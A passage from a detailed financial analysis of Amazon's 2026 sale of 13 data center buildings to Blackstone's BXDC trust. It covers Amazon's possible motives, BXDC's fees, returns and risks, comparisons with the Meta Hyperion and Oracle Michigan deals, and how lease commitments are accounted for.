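The $4.4 billion from the sale is about 2% of a year's spending of $220 billion. At the third quarter's rate, Amazon would spend it in less than six days. To cover the whole $42.4 billion outflow, Amazon would need nearly ten such sales a year, of buildings totaling about 6,200 megawatts (own arithmetic). As a way to fund the building program, the deal matters only if Amazon repeats it.

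Even then, Amazon would soon run out of new shells to sell. Amazon does not split its capex forecast between buildings and shorter-lived equipment, but Blackstone's older Northern Virginia portfolio gives a rough idea of the split. The properties there accounted for about 8% of the combined value of the buildings and AWS's planned fit-out, permanent improvements for 26%, and servers and other equipment for 66% (own arithmetic).

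If all of Amazon's $220 billion went into data centers in those proportions, about $17 billion would go into land and shells. Selling all of that property on BXDC's terms would raise about $15 billion, or 7% of capex (own arithmetic). The real limit is probably lower, because some of the forecast spending is for other things and AI chips are very expensive. Amazon could also sell older buildings, but that would be a one-time source of cash.

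To raise much more, Amazon would have to include the power and cooling systems in the sale. Shells and permanent improvements together would be about a third of capex, or $75 billion a year (own arithmetic). A property investor might buy those systems too, but would charge a higher rent and take on more risk of having to replace them.

Nick Pell's "roadmap" is therefore plausible for BXDC, which could grow a great deal with a few billion dollars of purchases a year. For Amazon, such sales would still be a minor source of money, and it has not promised a second one.

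### What Amazon has said

Amazon's only public explanation for the sale is Prasad Kalyanaraman's remark about expanding responsibly. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors on the October call that Amazon has the means to fund its AI plan. Jassy was speaking about the whole plan, less than two weeks before Amazon signed the agreement.

Rojas describes the sale as one of several moves by AWS to bring in outside money as demand grows. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of deals, but Amazon has not confirmed it. The other possible reasons are also inferences.

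### Moving money from buildings into chips

A company "recycles" capital when it sells a finished asset and puts the money into a new one. Amazon has an obvious use for the money in AWS, whose operating income rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later, an increase of about $26 billion at an annual rate. That increase equals 12% of what Amazon spent on property and equipment in the latest 12 months, or 22% of what it spent in the 12 months before (own arithmetic). These are crude estimates of the return on new investment, since some of the spending was for warehouses and some of the new equipment has yet to earn anything, but both are well above the 6.25% to 8% a year that the sale is likely to cost.

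High returns on chips explain why Amazon wants to raise money, but not why it would sell buildings instead of issuing bonds, which could pay for the same chips. Chips are also a riskier investment than long-lived buildings, and selling safe assets to buy risky ones can raise a company's average return without making it more valuable.

AWS is probably held back more by the supply of chips, electricity and construction crews than by a lack of cash, so recycling capital is a weaker reason to sell. Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, and AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in unfulfilled orders. Amazon also has plenty of borrowed money available to meet that demand.

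### Finding investors besides bondholders

There is better evidence that Amazon wants a wider range of investors. In little more than a year it has sought money from banks, buyers of bonds in three currencies, lenders that take hardware as collateral, a property trust and buyers of convertible bonds. It had not sold convertible bonds since 2000, according to 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026).

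The July bond sale may have encouraged the search. According to 金融界, Bank of America called it the worst performance by a hyperscaler's new bonds since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. Amazon told bankers at the time that it planned no more borrowing in 2026, but it issued the sterling bonds two months later. Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026) put orders at over £12 billion, nearly three times the £4.25 billion that Amazon raised. Demand was still weaker than for Alphabet's sterling bonds, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger, But Demand Cools* (2026).

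Other companies are also seeking funding beyond ordinary bonds. Eight of them, including Meta and Oracle, announced plans in 2026 to raise a total of $486 billion from shares and share-linked securities, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮* (2026).

The sale to BXDC brings in another $2.5 billion from mortgage lenders and $1.9 billion from BXDC's shareholders. Some of these investors may already own Amazon bonds, but many REIT shareholders want rental income and would not otherwise lend to Amazon.

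The benefit to Amazon would be a lower interest rate on its other borrowing. By a rough calculation, if the buildings are worth $3.5 billion to $5.0 billion in 2038, the sale costs about 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year more than a 6% bond, after allowing for Amazon's stake and the mortgages. That is $9 million to $75 million a year on $4.4 billion. To recover it, Amazon would need an interest rate 0.04 to 0.3 percentage points lower on a $25 billion bond sale (own arithmetic).

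A saving of 0.04 points is believable, but 0.3 points is not, because the entire extra yield that Amazon offered on its longest bonds in July was only about 0.2 points. The deal could therefore pay for itself in this way if the buildings lose value, but probably not if they keep their value.

A small, slightly expensive first sale could still make sense as a trial. Amazon expects to spend much more in 2027, and it would benefit from having a tested contract and a willing buyer before it needs them. This explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for both the deal's small size and why it came alongside so many other new kinds of financing.

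### Keeping room to borrow

Selling property could also leave Amazon more room to borrow later, but this deal adds very little. If the deal counts as a sale, the lease liability will be about $0.8 billion smaller than the debt from a bond issue of the same size. That difference is less than 0.4% (own arithmetic) of the $225 billion of total debt that Stanciuc reported in June, which was up 50% in a year. The total probably includes leases, and an analyst who counts leases as debt would count this one too.

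Bondholders would hardly notice the sale of $5.0 billion of buildings, but repeated sales totaling $50 billion could make Amazon's bonds less attractive. Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) explains that the convertible bonds rank behind Amazon's secured debt, up to the value of the assets that secure it. If Amazon went bankrupt, lenders whose loans were secured by its hardware would be paid from that hardware first, and ordinary bondholders would share what remained. Each sale of a campus also replaces long-lasting buildings with cash, which Amazon may spend on chips that wear out or become outdated within a few years.

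### Better reported cash flow

If the deal counts as a sale, it will also improve Amazon's reported free cash flow, which investors watch. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day it reported third-quarter results, and D'Innocenzio partly blamed worries about how quickly the company was using up cash. Closing by the agreement's 31 December deadline would put the money into the 2026 accounts, although year-end deadlines are common and the parties can extend this one.

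The fall in the share price is unlikely to have prompted the deal, because Amazon signed only 13 days later, and a $5.0 billion property sale with committed lenders normally takes months to arrange. Free cash flow had already turned negative by June, so Amazon could have been concerned about it earlier. But the sale offsets only a tenth of the outflow and adds rent every year afterwards, so the better cash flow looks like a side effect of the deal.

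### Passing on the risk of surplus buildings

Amazon could be worried about building too many data centers. If AWS has more than it needs in 2038, or if its chips require a different kind of building by then, BXDC and the mortgage lenders will bear most of the loss on these 13.

The sale gives Amazon no such protection before 2038, because AWS owes the rent whether or not it needs the space. If demand for AI disappoints, Amazon will probably have surplus space much sooner. The shells are also the part of a data center least likely to become outdated, and BXDC is not buying the servers.

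Amazon's other plans suggest it isn't very worried about a surplus. Jassy expects AWS's sales to grow by 40% in each of the next two years, and 金融界 put the company's total spending commitments at $883 billion in October. If Amazon seriously expected a surplus, it would sell more than 13 buildings or build less.

However, Amazon chose which buildings to offer. It knows much more than BXDC about which campuses it will need in 12 years, and it may have picked the ones it expects to need least. No public document shows this, and Amazon's 24.9% stake gives it some reason not to sell bad buildings. But a buyer with this suspicion would ask for a higher cap rate, and BXDC did get a higher one than Digital Realty accepted in Virginia.

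The right to leave after 12 years is largely the same benefit from the tenant's side. An owner can leave at any time if it can find a buyer or another tenant. If AWS left at the end of 2032, it would still owe about $2.6 billion for the last six years of the lease (own arithmetic), less anything it recovered by subletting. The sale therefore makes leaving harder until 2038 and easier afterwards, because AWS can then hand the buildings back without selling them.

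### Reasons to keep the buildings

Amazon might sell the buildings to pass on some of the risk that they will lose value. It could easily borrow the money instead, but it would then keep all of that risk. Two weeks after BXDC announced the purchase, Amazon raised $13 billion from convertible bonds, about three times what the sale will bring in. In September it also sold sterling bonds with a 12-year term, the same length as the lease.

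Amazon also gives up some control over the buildings. This should make little practical difference before 2038, because few companies would want to demolish a new data center within 12 years.

The possible loss of future value is harder to dismiss. Grid connections are scarce, and Amazon is selling most of its interest in 647 megawatts of them while customers take all the capacity it can install. AWS can renew the lease, but if the renewal rent follows the market, it will have to pay more because of that scarcity.

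Amazon has plenty of other property, at least in Indiana, that would gain from the same scarcity. At the portfolio's average price, the nine buildings sold there are worth about $3.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the $33 billion program Rojas describes (own arithmetic). The comparison is loose because the $33 billion probably includes servers and other equipment.

At the same average price, the four Mississippi buildings would be worth about $1.5 billion (own arithmetic). The accounts of the deal give no total for Amazon's program in that state. Fewer companies are likely to compete for those sites, so Amazon probably gave up less by selling them. It may also prefer that someone else own most of them in 2038.

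## What the Blackstone trust earns and risks

BXDC's shareholders will own most of whatever the buildings are worth in 2038. They invested before Blackstone had chosen any properties. Renaissance Capital (2026), a research firm that follows IPOs, reports that they received bonus shares equal to 1% of their investment, which lowered the effective price from the advertised $20 a share to $19.80. At that price, the $2.0 billion that BXDC eventually raised works out at about 101 million shares (own arithmetic).

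BXDC kept the money in cash, which earned a little under 4% a year between the IPO and the end of June (own arithmetic). Quartr's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) Registration filing summary* (2026) gives six to twelve months as the expected time for investing all the proceeds. Blackstone had waived its fees for the first six months, a waiver that ended in mid-November, within days of the announcement. Without a deal, shareholders would soon have been paying Blackstone fees to manage cash it had not invested. A buyer in that position may be less patient than it should be, although the 7.0% cap rate does not suggest that BXDC overpaid.

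### Blackstone's fees and other interests

Blackstone manages Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) for a fee. On the August earnings call, BXDC's chief financial officer, Tony Marone, said the base fee was 1% of the company's market capitalization (share price times number of shares). The percentage falls as the company grows. At $16 a share, the fee would be about $16 million a year by this report's calculation.

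Blackstone can also earn an incentive fee of 0.25% of market capitalization. It earns the fee for a quarter only if the shares are above the $20 IPO price and have returned at least 8% at an annual rate. Marone did not specify whether the 0.25% is a yearly or a quarterly rate. At $22 a share, the fee would cost shareholders about $5.6 million a year if the rate is yearly and $22 million if quarterly (own arithmetic).

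BXDC describes these fees as entirely tied to the performance of its stock. This is only partly true, because market capitalization also rises when a company sells more shares. If BXDC sold 50 million new shares at $16, Blackstone's base fee would rise by up to $8 million a year (own arithmetic), even if existing shareholders gained nothing. Still, a fee based on total assets would be worse, because Blackstone could raise it by having BXDC borrow. Blackstone and its employees also bought 11% of the IPO, so they lose money when the shares fall.

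The people who choose BXDC's investments have other jobs at Blackstone. According to Blackstone's published biographies, Mike Forman, BXDC's chief investment officer, also runs Blackstone's property acquisitions in the Americas. He sits on the boards of QTS and AirTrunk, two data center companies that Blackstone controls. Greg Blank and Michael Diverio, who are on BXDC's investment committee, also sit on both boards.

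Forman may therefore have to decide whether a good building goes to BXDC or to another Blackstone fund. In late June, when BXDC had $2 billion and no property, other Blackstone funds agreed to sell their stakes in the three Northern Virginia data centers to Digital Realty. Those buildings are in the largest US data center market, so they fit BXDC's stated strategy better than a campus in Mississippi does. Forman was one of the two executives Blackstone quoted for the sellers.

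Innocent reasons probably explain why Blackstone did not sell the stakes to BXDC. Digital Realty already owned part of the buildings, and the stakes cost $3.5 billion, more than BXDC had raised. A sale to BXDC would also have put Blackstone on both sides of the deal. Still, the episode shows how the conflict could arise.

Another conflict could arise when the lease ends. In its August presentation, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust says Blackstone's data center businesses have 12 gigawatts of leased capacity and land for another 19. If Amazon considers leaving Indiana in 2038, Blackstone's QTS could well be one of the landlords offering it space. Most of BXDC's directors are independent, which helps when BXDC buys something from a Blackstone company but does much less to stop a Blackstone company from competing for BXDC's only tenant.

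### Returns after mortgage interest

The ventures will have equal amounts of debt and equity, so the owners' return in the first year is easy to calculate:

Return on equity = 7% + (7% − mortgage rate)

Each extra percentage point of interest lowers the return by a full point. BXDC has not disclosed the mortgage rate, so the table covers several possible rates.

| Mortgage rate | Interest, $ million | Income left, $ million | Return on $2.5 billion of equity | BXDC's cash earnings per share, after fees |
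|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 138 | 213 | 8.5% | $1.29 |
| 6% | 150 | 200 | 8.0% | $1.20 |
| 7% | 175 | 175 | 7.0% | $1.01 |
| 8% | 200 | 150 | 6.0% | $0.83 |

(All figures are own arithmetic. The last column takes BXDC's 75.1% share and subtracts a $16 million management fee and $13 million for overhead and its credit line, extrapolated from the second quarter.)

Lenders usually charge more for a non-recourse mortgage than for the tenant's own bonds, and Amazon was paying around 6% in November. A mortgage rate of 6% to 7% therefore seems more likely than 5.5%. At those rates, borrowing adds at most one percentage point to the first year's return and may add nothing.

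Even so, the purchase should raise BXDC's earnings considerably. In the third quarter, BXDC earned $0.17 a share, or $0.68 at an annual rate, with no fee to pay. These figures are adjusted funds from operations, the measure REITs prefer, which leaves out depreciation and some one-time costs. At a mortgage rate of 6% to 7%, the Amazon buildings would add about 50% to 75% to the annual figure (own arithmetic).

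Borrowing helps more over time because the rent on the whole $5.0 billion rises while the interest on a fixed-rate loan stays the same. At 6% interest, the owners' income after interest grows from $200 million in the first year to $322 million in the twelfth, or 4.4% a year, while the rent grows by 2.75% a year (own arithmetic).

The total return also depends on what the buildings are worth when the lease ends. This table assumes interest-only mortgages at 6% that last the full 12 years.

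| Value of the buildings after 12 years | Yearly return without debt | Yearly return on equity with the mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| $6.9 billion | 9.75% | 12.8% |
| $5.0 billion | about 8% | 9.8% |
| $3.5 billion | about 6.25% | 6.5% |
| $2.5 billion | 4.9% | 3.2% |

(All figures are own arithmetic, before BXDC's fees and overhead.)

The return with mortgages does not fall below 3.2% even if the buildings become worthless, because the lenders would take the rest of the loss. This assumes that Amazon pays all its rent and the owners receive everything left after interest.

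If the buildings are worth between $3.5 billion and $5.0 billion in 2038, the owners earn 6.5% to 9.8% a year. Fees and overhead reduce the return to BXDC's shareholders by about 1.5 points, to roughly 5% to 8.3% (own arithmetic). An Amazon bond pays about 6% and carries no risk from the Mississippi property market. On these figures, a shareholder who paid $20 gets a modest reward for the extra risk, or no reward at the lower end of the range.

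### One tenant

All of BXDC's rent will come from Amazon. BXDC responds to this risk by noting that Amazon has an AA credit rating and that the parent company guarantees the payments. That reasoning is sound for the first 12 years, because companies with that rating rarely default within a decade, and Amazon has large retail and advertising businesses that could help pay the rent if demand for AI collapsed.

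A drop in Amazon's credit rating could hurt BXDC even if Amazon kept paying its rent on time. If the rating fell to BBB by 2035, for example, a buyer would pay less for the buildings and a lender would charge more to refinance them.

BXDC could reduce its dependence on Amazon by buying buildings leased to Microsoft or Google. That would help if Amazon alone ran into trouble or left a site, but much less in a general slump, when all the hyperscalers might want less space at once.

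### Finding a tenant in 2038

BXDC's best argument about reletting is the shortage of empty data centers in the US. Its August presentation shows vacancy falling from 10.2% in 2019 to 1.3% in 2025, while market rents doubled between 2021 and 2025. If Amazon left now, BXDC could probably find another tenant for its northern Indiana property quickly.

Amazon's lease runs for 12 years, though, and the market could change before it ends. The same figures show that a tenth of the space was empty only seven years before this deal. The rent figures are also a poor match for these buildings, because they cover leases of 5 to 10 megawatts, while BXDC's buildings are shells averaging about 50 megawatts.

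New supply could be a bigger problem. Nick Pell told analysts in August that US data center leasing would probably exceed 20 gigawatts in 2026, up from 13 in 2025, and that he expected the sector to double in size within several years. Many of those leases will run for 12 to 15 years, so BXDC could be looking for a tenant at the same time as the owners of many other buildings of the same age.

Losing one campus would reduce the owners' income by a larger percentage than the rent. If the rent is the same for every building, and Amazon renews in Indiana at the year-12 rent but leaves Mississippi, the ventures would lose 31% of their rent. Interest would stay at $150 million, so the income left for the owners would fall by 45%, from $322 million to $177 million (own arithmetic). The ventures would also have to pay property tax, insurance and upkeep on four empty buildings.

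The loss could be smaller if each loan is secured only by its own campus, because the owners could then let the lenders take the Mississippi campus and still keep the Indiana one. BXDC's 8-K mentions a commitment letter for each loan but does not specify whether either loan is secured by both campuses.

### Aging design

A data center can become outdated before it wears out. When an analyst asked in August whether BXDC preferred buildings for training AI models or for running them, Pell replied that BXDC was "pretty agnostic" and was investing in the growth of computing generally. This makes sense for a landlord with a 12-year lease, because AWS chooses the equipment and has to replace whatever becomes obsolete before 2038.

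Powered shells carry less of this risk than complete data centers, but a shell still fixes features such as floor strength and the space for cooling equipment. A tenant in 2038 might want the power supply but not the building. If conversion cost $1 million per megawatt, an illustrative figure, the total would be $647 million, about a quarter of the equity the owners are putting in now (own arithmetic).

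### Power rights if Amazon leaves

Pell said in August that BXDC's strategy involved "no power or entitlement risk". That claim is reasonable for a finished building with a working grid connection and a tenant, but only until the lease ends. After that, the risk depends on whether AWS holds the right to draw the power, which BXDC has not disclosed.

BXDC's presentation cites an estimate that new applications for power in top markets take more than seven years, which suggests how valuable that right is. The delay is the owners' best protection if the right stays with the buildings, because a hyperscaler that needed capacity quickly would have few alternatives. If AWS takes the right with it, the owners would have to apply for power themselves and face the same wait.

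Suppose the campuses would be worth $6.9 billion in 2038 with power and a tenant, but the owners have to wait seven years for a new power connection. Discounted at 9.75% a year, they would be worth only about $3.6 billion in 2038, before subtracting any upkeep or interest during the wait (own arithmetic). Power may be quicker to get in Mississippi than in a top market, but that would also make the existing connection less valuable.

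A buyer would normally have checked the power contracts before signing, and BXDC's lenders have good reason to ask that the rights under them stay with the property.

### Refinancing and inflation

The mortgages may fall due long before the lease ends. If they last five years and the ventures refinance them at 8% instead of 6%, yearly interest rises from $150 million to $200 million. The owners would then have $201 million left in year 6, about the same as in year 1, because the higher interest would offset five years of rent increases (own arithmetic).

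Ten-year loans would create a different problem, because they would fall due with only two years left on the lease. If a new lender then offered only $2.0 billion, the owners would have to find $500 million, including $376 million from BXDC (own arithmetic). Amazon could easily pay its part, but BXDC might have to sell shares at a bad time or accept a poor deal on a lease extension.

BXDC argues that steady rent from a strong tenant makes the buildings easy to finance, and that Blackstone knows the lenders well. Both claims are true today. But lenders will care less about Amazon's credit rating as the lease nears its end, so BXDC would be wise to refinance well before then.

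As long as the mortgage rate is fixed, inflation is a smaller danger than the 2.75% rent increases suggest, because it reduces the real value of the debt as well as the rent. If prices rose 4% a year, the $322 million left for the owners in year 12 would be worth $209 million in first-year dollars, slightly more than they started with (own arithmetic). This protection ends when the loans fall due. Lasting inflation of 4% would probably raise interest rates and lower the price a buyer would pay for rent rising at only 2.75%.

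### Whether the purchase fits the strategy

The buildings are new, and the tenant and lease terms match what BXDC told investors it wanted. The location and the amount of debt fit less well.

In its presentation, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) defines the "tier 1 markets" of its strategy as large, established primary markets, tier 2 as growing secondary markets, and tier 3 as smaller or emerging ones. Mississippi belongs in tier 2 or 3 by that definition. Northern Indiana is harder to place. BXDC counts it as part of greater Chicago, which is clearly tier 1, but also calls it the fastest-growing part of that market, which suggests it is still becoming established.

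On the August call, Ari Klein, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked whether BXDC would go beyond tier 1 to buy from hyperscalers. Pell replied that BXDC was focused on putting its IPO money into the kinds of property it had already described. Three months later, BXDC committed nearly all of that money to a portfolio of 13 buildings, four of them in Mississippi.

BXDC had left itself room to do this. Its presentation lists "Primarily Tier 1" among its criteria, with a note that some purchases may not meet them all. Nine of the 13 buildings are in greater Chicago, which could count as "primarily". Still, a shareholder who listened to Pell's answer in August would have had little reason to expect BXDC to buy data centers in Mississippi.

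BXDC also aims to keep debt at about 40% of the value of its property over the long term, but this deal starts at 50%. The presentation allows temporary exceptions. To reach 40% without repaying loans, BXDC would have to buy about $0.9 billion of property with no debt, assuming the value of its existing buildings stays the same (own arithmetic).

### The share price and the next purchase

BXDC will have very little of its IPO money left after closing. It had an unused $1 billion credit line in August, but spending all of it on more buildings would raise its debt to about 60% of the value of its buildings (own calculation). It also has to pay out most of its taxable income. To grow significantly, it will therefore have to sell new shares, and their price will determine whether existing shareholders benefit from the growth.

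| Date in 2026 | BXDC's share price |
|---|---|
| 13 May, IPO | $20.00 |
| 27 May, close | $22.02 |
| Early November | $15.35 |
| 16 November, before the market opened | up 6.2%, or more than 8% by another report |
| 16 November, during trading | up more than 9% at one point |

The May closing price comes from Stock Analysis' *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. (BXDC)*, and the early rise on 16 November comes from 金融界's *黑石数字基础设施信托收购AWS合资企业75%股权 估值约50亿美元* (2026). The percentages for that day measure moves within a few hours, not the change at the close, so they do not show whether the gain lasted.

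At $15.35 a share, BXDC was worth about $1.55 billion, or less than 80 cents for each dollar of its roughly $2.0 billion in cash, even though it had no significant debt (own arithmetic). Investors may have expected data center prices to fall, or doubted that Blackstone would spend the money well.

The deal probably accounts for most of the rise on 16 November. BXDC's third-quarter earnings beat analysts' forecasts by only a cent a share, according to 金融界, and earnings from cash are easy to predict. A 9% gain from $15.35 would put the shares near $16.70, well below the IPO price (own arithmetic).

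Suppose BXDC sells $500 million of new shares and invests the money on the same terms as the Amazon deal, with 6% mortgages. If the shares sell for $20, cash earnings rise from $1.16 to $1.21 a share. If they sell for $16, earnings fall from $1.20 to $1.18, because BXDC has to issue 31 million shares instead of 25 million to raise the same amount. The break-even price is about $17, before the cost of selling the shares (own arithmetic). Below that price, another deal like this one would make BXDC bigger but slightly reduce existing shareholders' earnings per share, while Blackstone's base fee would still rise.

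Pell argued in August that the stock market favored purchases because shares in other data center REITs had risen by about 30% that year. BXDC's own shares did not follow them. He said he did not think a wave of AI companies going public would make it harder to raise money. Anthropic has since listed, so BXDC's next share sale may test that view.

Dina quotes BXDC's claim that including hyperscaler sale-leasebacks "doubles our total addressable market", meaning the total value of property BXDC could in principle buy. BXDC had earlier put that market at about $275 billion in 2025 and more than $1 trillion by 2030, counting only finished data centers owned by third parties. Hyperscalers own many buildings themselves, so including them could plausibly double the total, but that total counts existing buildings, most of which are not for sale.

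A larger market would give BXDC more choice and perhaps better prices, but not more money to spend. Forman told analysts in August, when the $2 billion was still unspent, that BXDC already had "more opportunities than we have capital for".

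## Similar deals and how their lease commitments are counted

Outside investors own many of the data centers that hyperscalers use, but they usually acquire them by paying for construction or buying from a developer. How they acquire a data center affects who loses money if the tenant leaves and how much of the tenant's commitment counts as debt.

### Meta's Hyperion venture

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in northeast Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture to own it. Funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) puts the development costs at about $27 billion, which the partners share in proportion to their stakes. The money pays for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment as well as the buildings, so Hyperion's investors are probably financing much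 more of each data center than BXDC is.

According to Verdict, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash and Meta received a one-time payment of $3 billion. The payment was presumably for land and construction work Meta had already paid for. That part of the Hyperion deal resembles a sale-leaseback, but most of the investors' money goes into buildings that did not exist when they signed.

The venture relies heavily on debt. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports about $27 billion of bonds. Bloomberg puts the total private financing at $30 billion, so bonds may make up about nine tenths of it, compared with half for Amazon's buildings (this report's calculation).

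Meta will start renting the campus in 2029. Its first leases last four years and commit it to about $12.3 billion in rent, or $3.1 billion a year (own arithmetic). It can renew for a total of up to 20 years. In its announcement, Meta said this gave it "long-term strategic flexibility".

Bond investors would be unlikely to lend $27 billion against four years of rent, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. That starting figure is close to the amount of the bonds, which suggests that the guarantee mainly protects the bondholders.

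### Hyperion's accounting and its critics

Meta does not include the venture's buildings or bonds in its accounts. It discloses the $12.3 billion of rent in a note, and will record a lease liability only when the leases start. According to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), by the rating agency Moody's, Meta has to record the renewal rent only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. Meta has to record a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is "probable", which requires both that Meta will probably leave and that the campus has probably lost enough value to trigger the payment.

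If Meta thinks it will probably renew but is not reasonably certain, it can leave out both the renewal rent and the guarantee, even though it is likely to pay one or the other.

| What Meta does when the first leases end | What it pays after that | Liability at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Renews for the remaining 16 years, at the same yearly rent | about $49 billion | None |
| Leaves, and the campus is worth $10 billion less than the threshold | $10 billion | None |
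| Leaves, and the campus is worth more than the threshold | Nothing | None |

(Payments are own arithmetic and illustrative.)

Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* described Hyperion as a turning point in the use of separate companies to raise debt that "will never officially appear" on a technology company's balance sheet. This is true of the bonds but would not be true of the rent, because Meta will record a liability in 2029 for the first four years of rent. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, similarly told Fortune (2026) that hyperscalers had not avoided a liability for their leases, which was only "yet to be on the balance sheet".

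It is harder to decide whether Meta should consolidate the venture. If the venture is a variable interest entity, the answer depends more on control and exposure than on ownership, so Blue Owl's 80% stake is not decisive. Meta is managing construction, will manage the property, is the only tenant and guarantees much of the value. It evidently concluded that it does not control the activities that matter most, and its auditor would have reviewed that judgment, but an outsider could reasonably disagree.

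Meta may not have settled the type of lease either. Moody's quotes a filing for September 2025 in which Meta called the agreements "operating" leases, and the annual report three months later, in which it called them only "lease agreements". Meta does not have to classify the leases until they start. The classification tests count a tenant's residual value guarantee as well as its rent, so a guarantee this large could make it difficult to classify them as operating leases.

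Amazon's deal is easier to interpret. Its lease commitments also leave out most of the rent it might eventually pay, since it has committed to only $4.9 billion of a possible $17.6 billion. But BXDC has disclosed no residual value guarantee, so Amazon appears free to leave in 2038 without paying for any fall in the buildings' value, apart from the loss on its own 24.9% stake.

### An Amazon building bought from a developer

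In November 2026 Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million mortgage bond to help buy a new Amazon-leased data center in northern Virginia. Coen files the story under Affinius Capital and Corscale Data Centers, which are probably the building's investor and developer.

In a deal of this kind, the developer buys land, secures electricity and signs a lease with a hyperscaler such as Amazon, often before construction. It then builds the data center and sells it, with the lease in place, to a long-term owner. Because Amazon never owned the building, it receives no money from the sale, has no gain to report and does not need to show that a sale took place. Its lease liability stays the same when the landlord changes.

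Such buildings can be refinanced later, as Blackstone did with an older portfolio of ten buildings in Northern Virginia, all occupied by AWS. COPT Defense Properties, a listed landlord, developed them between 2013 and 2019 and still owns 10%, according to CommercialSearch. Blackstone's $550 million mortgage bond equals 55% of the buildings' estimated $1 billion value (own arithmetic). Blackstone used part of the money to repay a $335 million loan and took out $205 million in cash.

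The leases had an average of about 4.2 years left, or 21.5 if AWS used every renewal, so bond investors lent more than half of the portfolio's value with little guaranteed rent remaining. The land, worth nearly $879 million, helps explain why. It does not become obsolete, and another tenant would probably want it because it is in the busiest data center market in the US. BXDC cannot count on the same protection in Mississippi when its own mortgages come due.

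### Oracle's campus in Michigan

The third arrangement is a loan to build a project for a known tenant. In April 2026 the developer Related Digital (2026) announced financing for a $16 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan, designed for Oracle. Related Digital and funds affiliated with Blackstone are providing the equity. Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, are the main source of the fixed-rate debt. The campus will have three buildings with more than a gigawatt of capacity, and construction had begun on the first.

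The campus is part of Oracle's partnership with OpenAI. The lenders depend on Oracle's rent, and Oracle needs OpenAI or another customer to pay for the computing. Related Digital does not give the length of Oracle's lease or mention a guarantee. Oracle's data center leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, according to TechRadar, and it may have to pay for the campus long after its customer's contract ends. Oracle has warned that its lease terms may not match its customer contracts, according to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

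Amazon is a much more creditworthy tenant than Oracle. In February 2026 Moody's rated Amazon A1 and Oracle Baa2 with a negative outlook. Baa2 is the second-lowest investment-grade rating. BXDC cites S&P's rating of Amazon, AA, which is two steps higher than Moody's.

Lenders to the Michigan campus also take construction risk. If a transformer arrives a year late, the owners may owe interest while collecting no rent. BXDC's ventures avoid this risk because the buildings are finished and Amazon's lease starts at closing.

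### The four deals side by side

| | BXDC and Amazon | Hyperion | Virginia building | Michigan campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | BXDC 75.1%, Amazon 24.9% | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Blue Owl, once it buys | Related Digital and Blackstone funds |
| Tenant | Amazon | Meta | Amazon | Oracle |
| Stage of construction | Finished | Under construction | Newly built | Under construction |
| First lease term | 12 years on average | 4 years | Unconfirmed | Not announced; 15 to 19 years is usual for Oracle |
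| Guarantees | Amazon.com guarantees the rent | Meta guarantees residual value for 16 years, up to a cap | Unconfirmed | None announced |
| Who bears the residual risk | BXDC and Amazon as owners, then the mortgage lenders | Largely Meta, up to the cap | Probably Blue Owl, then the bondholders | Probably the owners, then the lenders |

Amazon has passed on more of the risk of falling property values than Meta has. Meta can leave eight years sooner, but doing so could cost it billions of dollars, whereas Amazon can leave without such a payment once its longer rent commitment ends.

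Of the deals described here, only Amazon's involves a hyperscaler selling finished buildings that it uses. The most similar transaction in 2026 is Amazon's own plan to lease back about $8 billion of Nvidia chips. BXDC presents purchases from hyperscalers as an addition to its market, which suggests that they have been uncommon, though a small sale could easily go unannounced.

### What appears as debt

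A hyperscaler's lease can be in one of three positions in its accounts:

- Once the building is available for use, the company records the present value of the rent as a liability.
- Before then, it discloses the future rent in a note, without discounting it.
- Rent for optional renewals usually appears in neither place.

If a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026 for a building that opens in 2029, the lease appears only in the notes to its financial statements for the first three years. The company records a liability in 2029, although its commitment has not changed since it signed.

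Amazon's new lease should skip the middle stage if the sale closes on time, because the buildings are already in use. The company will owe rent immediately and record about $3.6 billion as a liability.

A developer can raise money against a signed lease long before the tenant records it. Morgan Stanley's researchers noted that developers use these promises to borrow and build before the hyperscaler has paid anything, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The developer owes the debt. If the tenant's commitment is firm, the tenant is supporting borrowing that doesn't appear on its own balance sheet.

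Accounting choices can also change the reported figures. Microsoft decided in 2026 to spread the cost of its buildings over a longer period. CFO Dive reports that more of its future data center leases will therefore be classified as operating leases rather than finance leases, and that the change cut Microsoft's capex forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Microsoft still needs the same buildings. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year building life but only 40% of a 30-year life (own arithmetic), so the same lease can be a finance lease under the shorter life and an operating lease under the longer one.

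### The latest totals

Five companies' latest filings as of 22 November showed a total of about $1.3 trillion in signed leases that had not yet started, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026). The table gives the most recent figure for each company.

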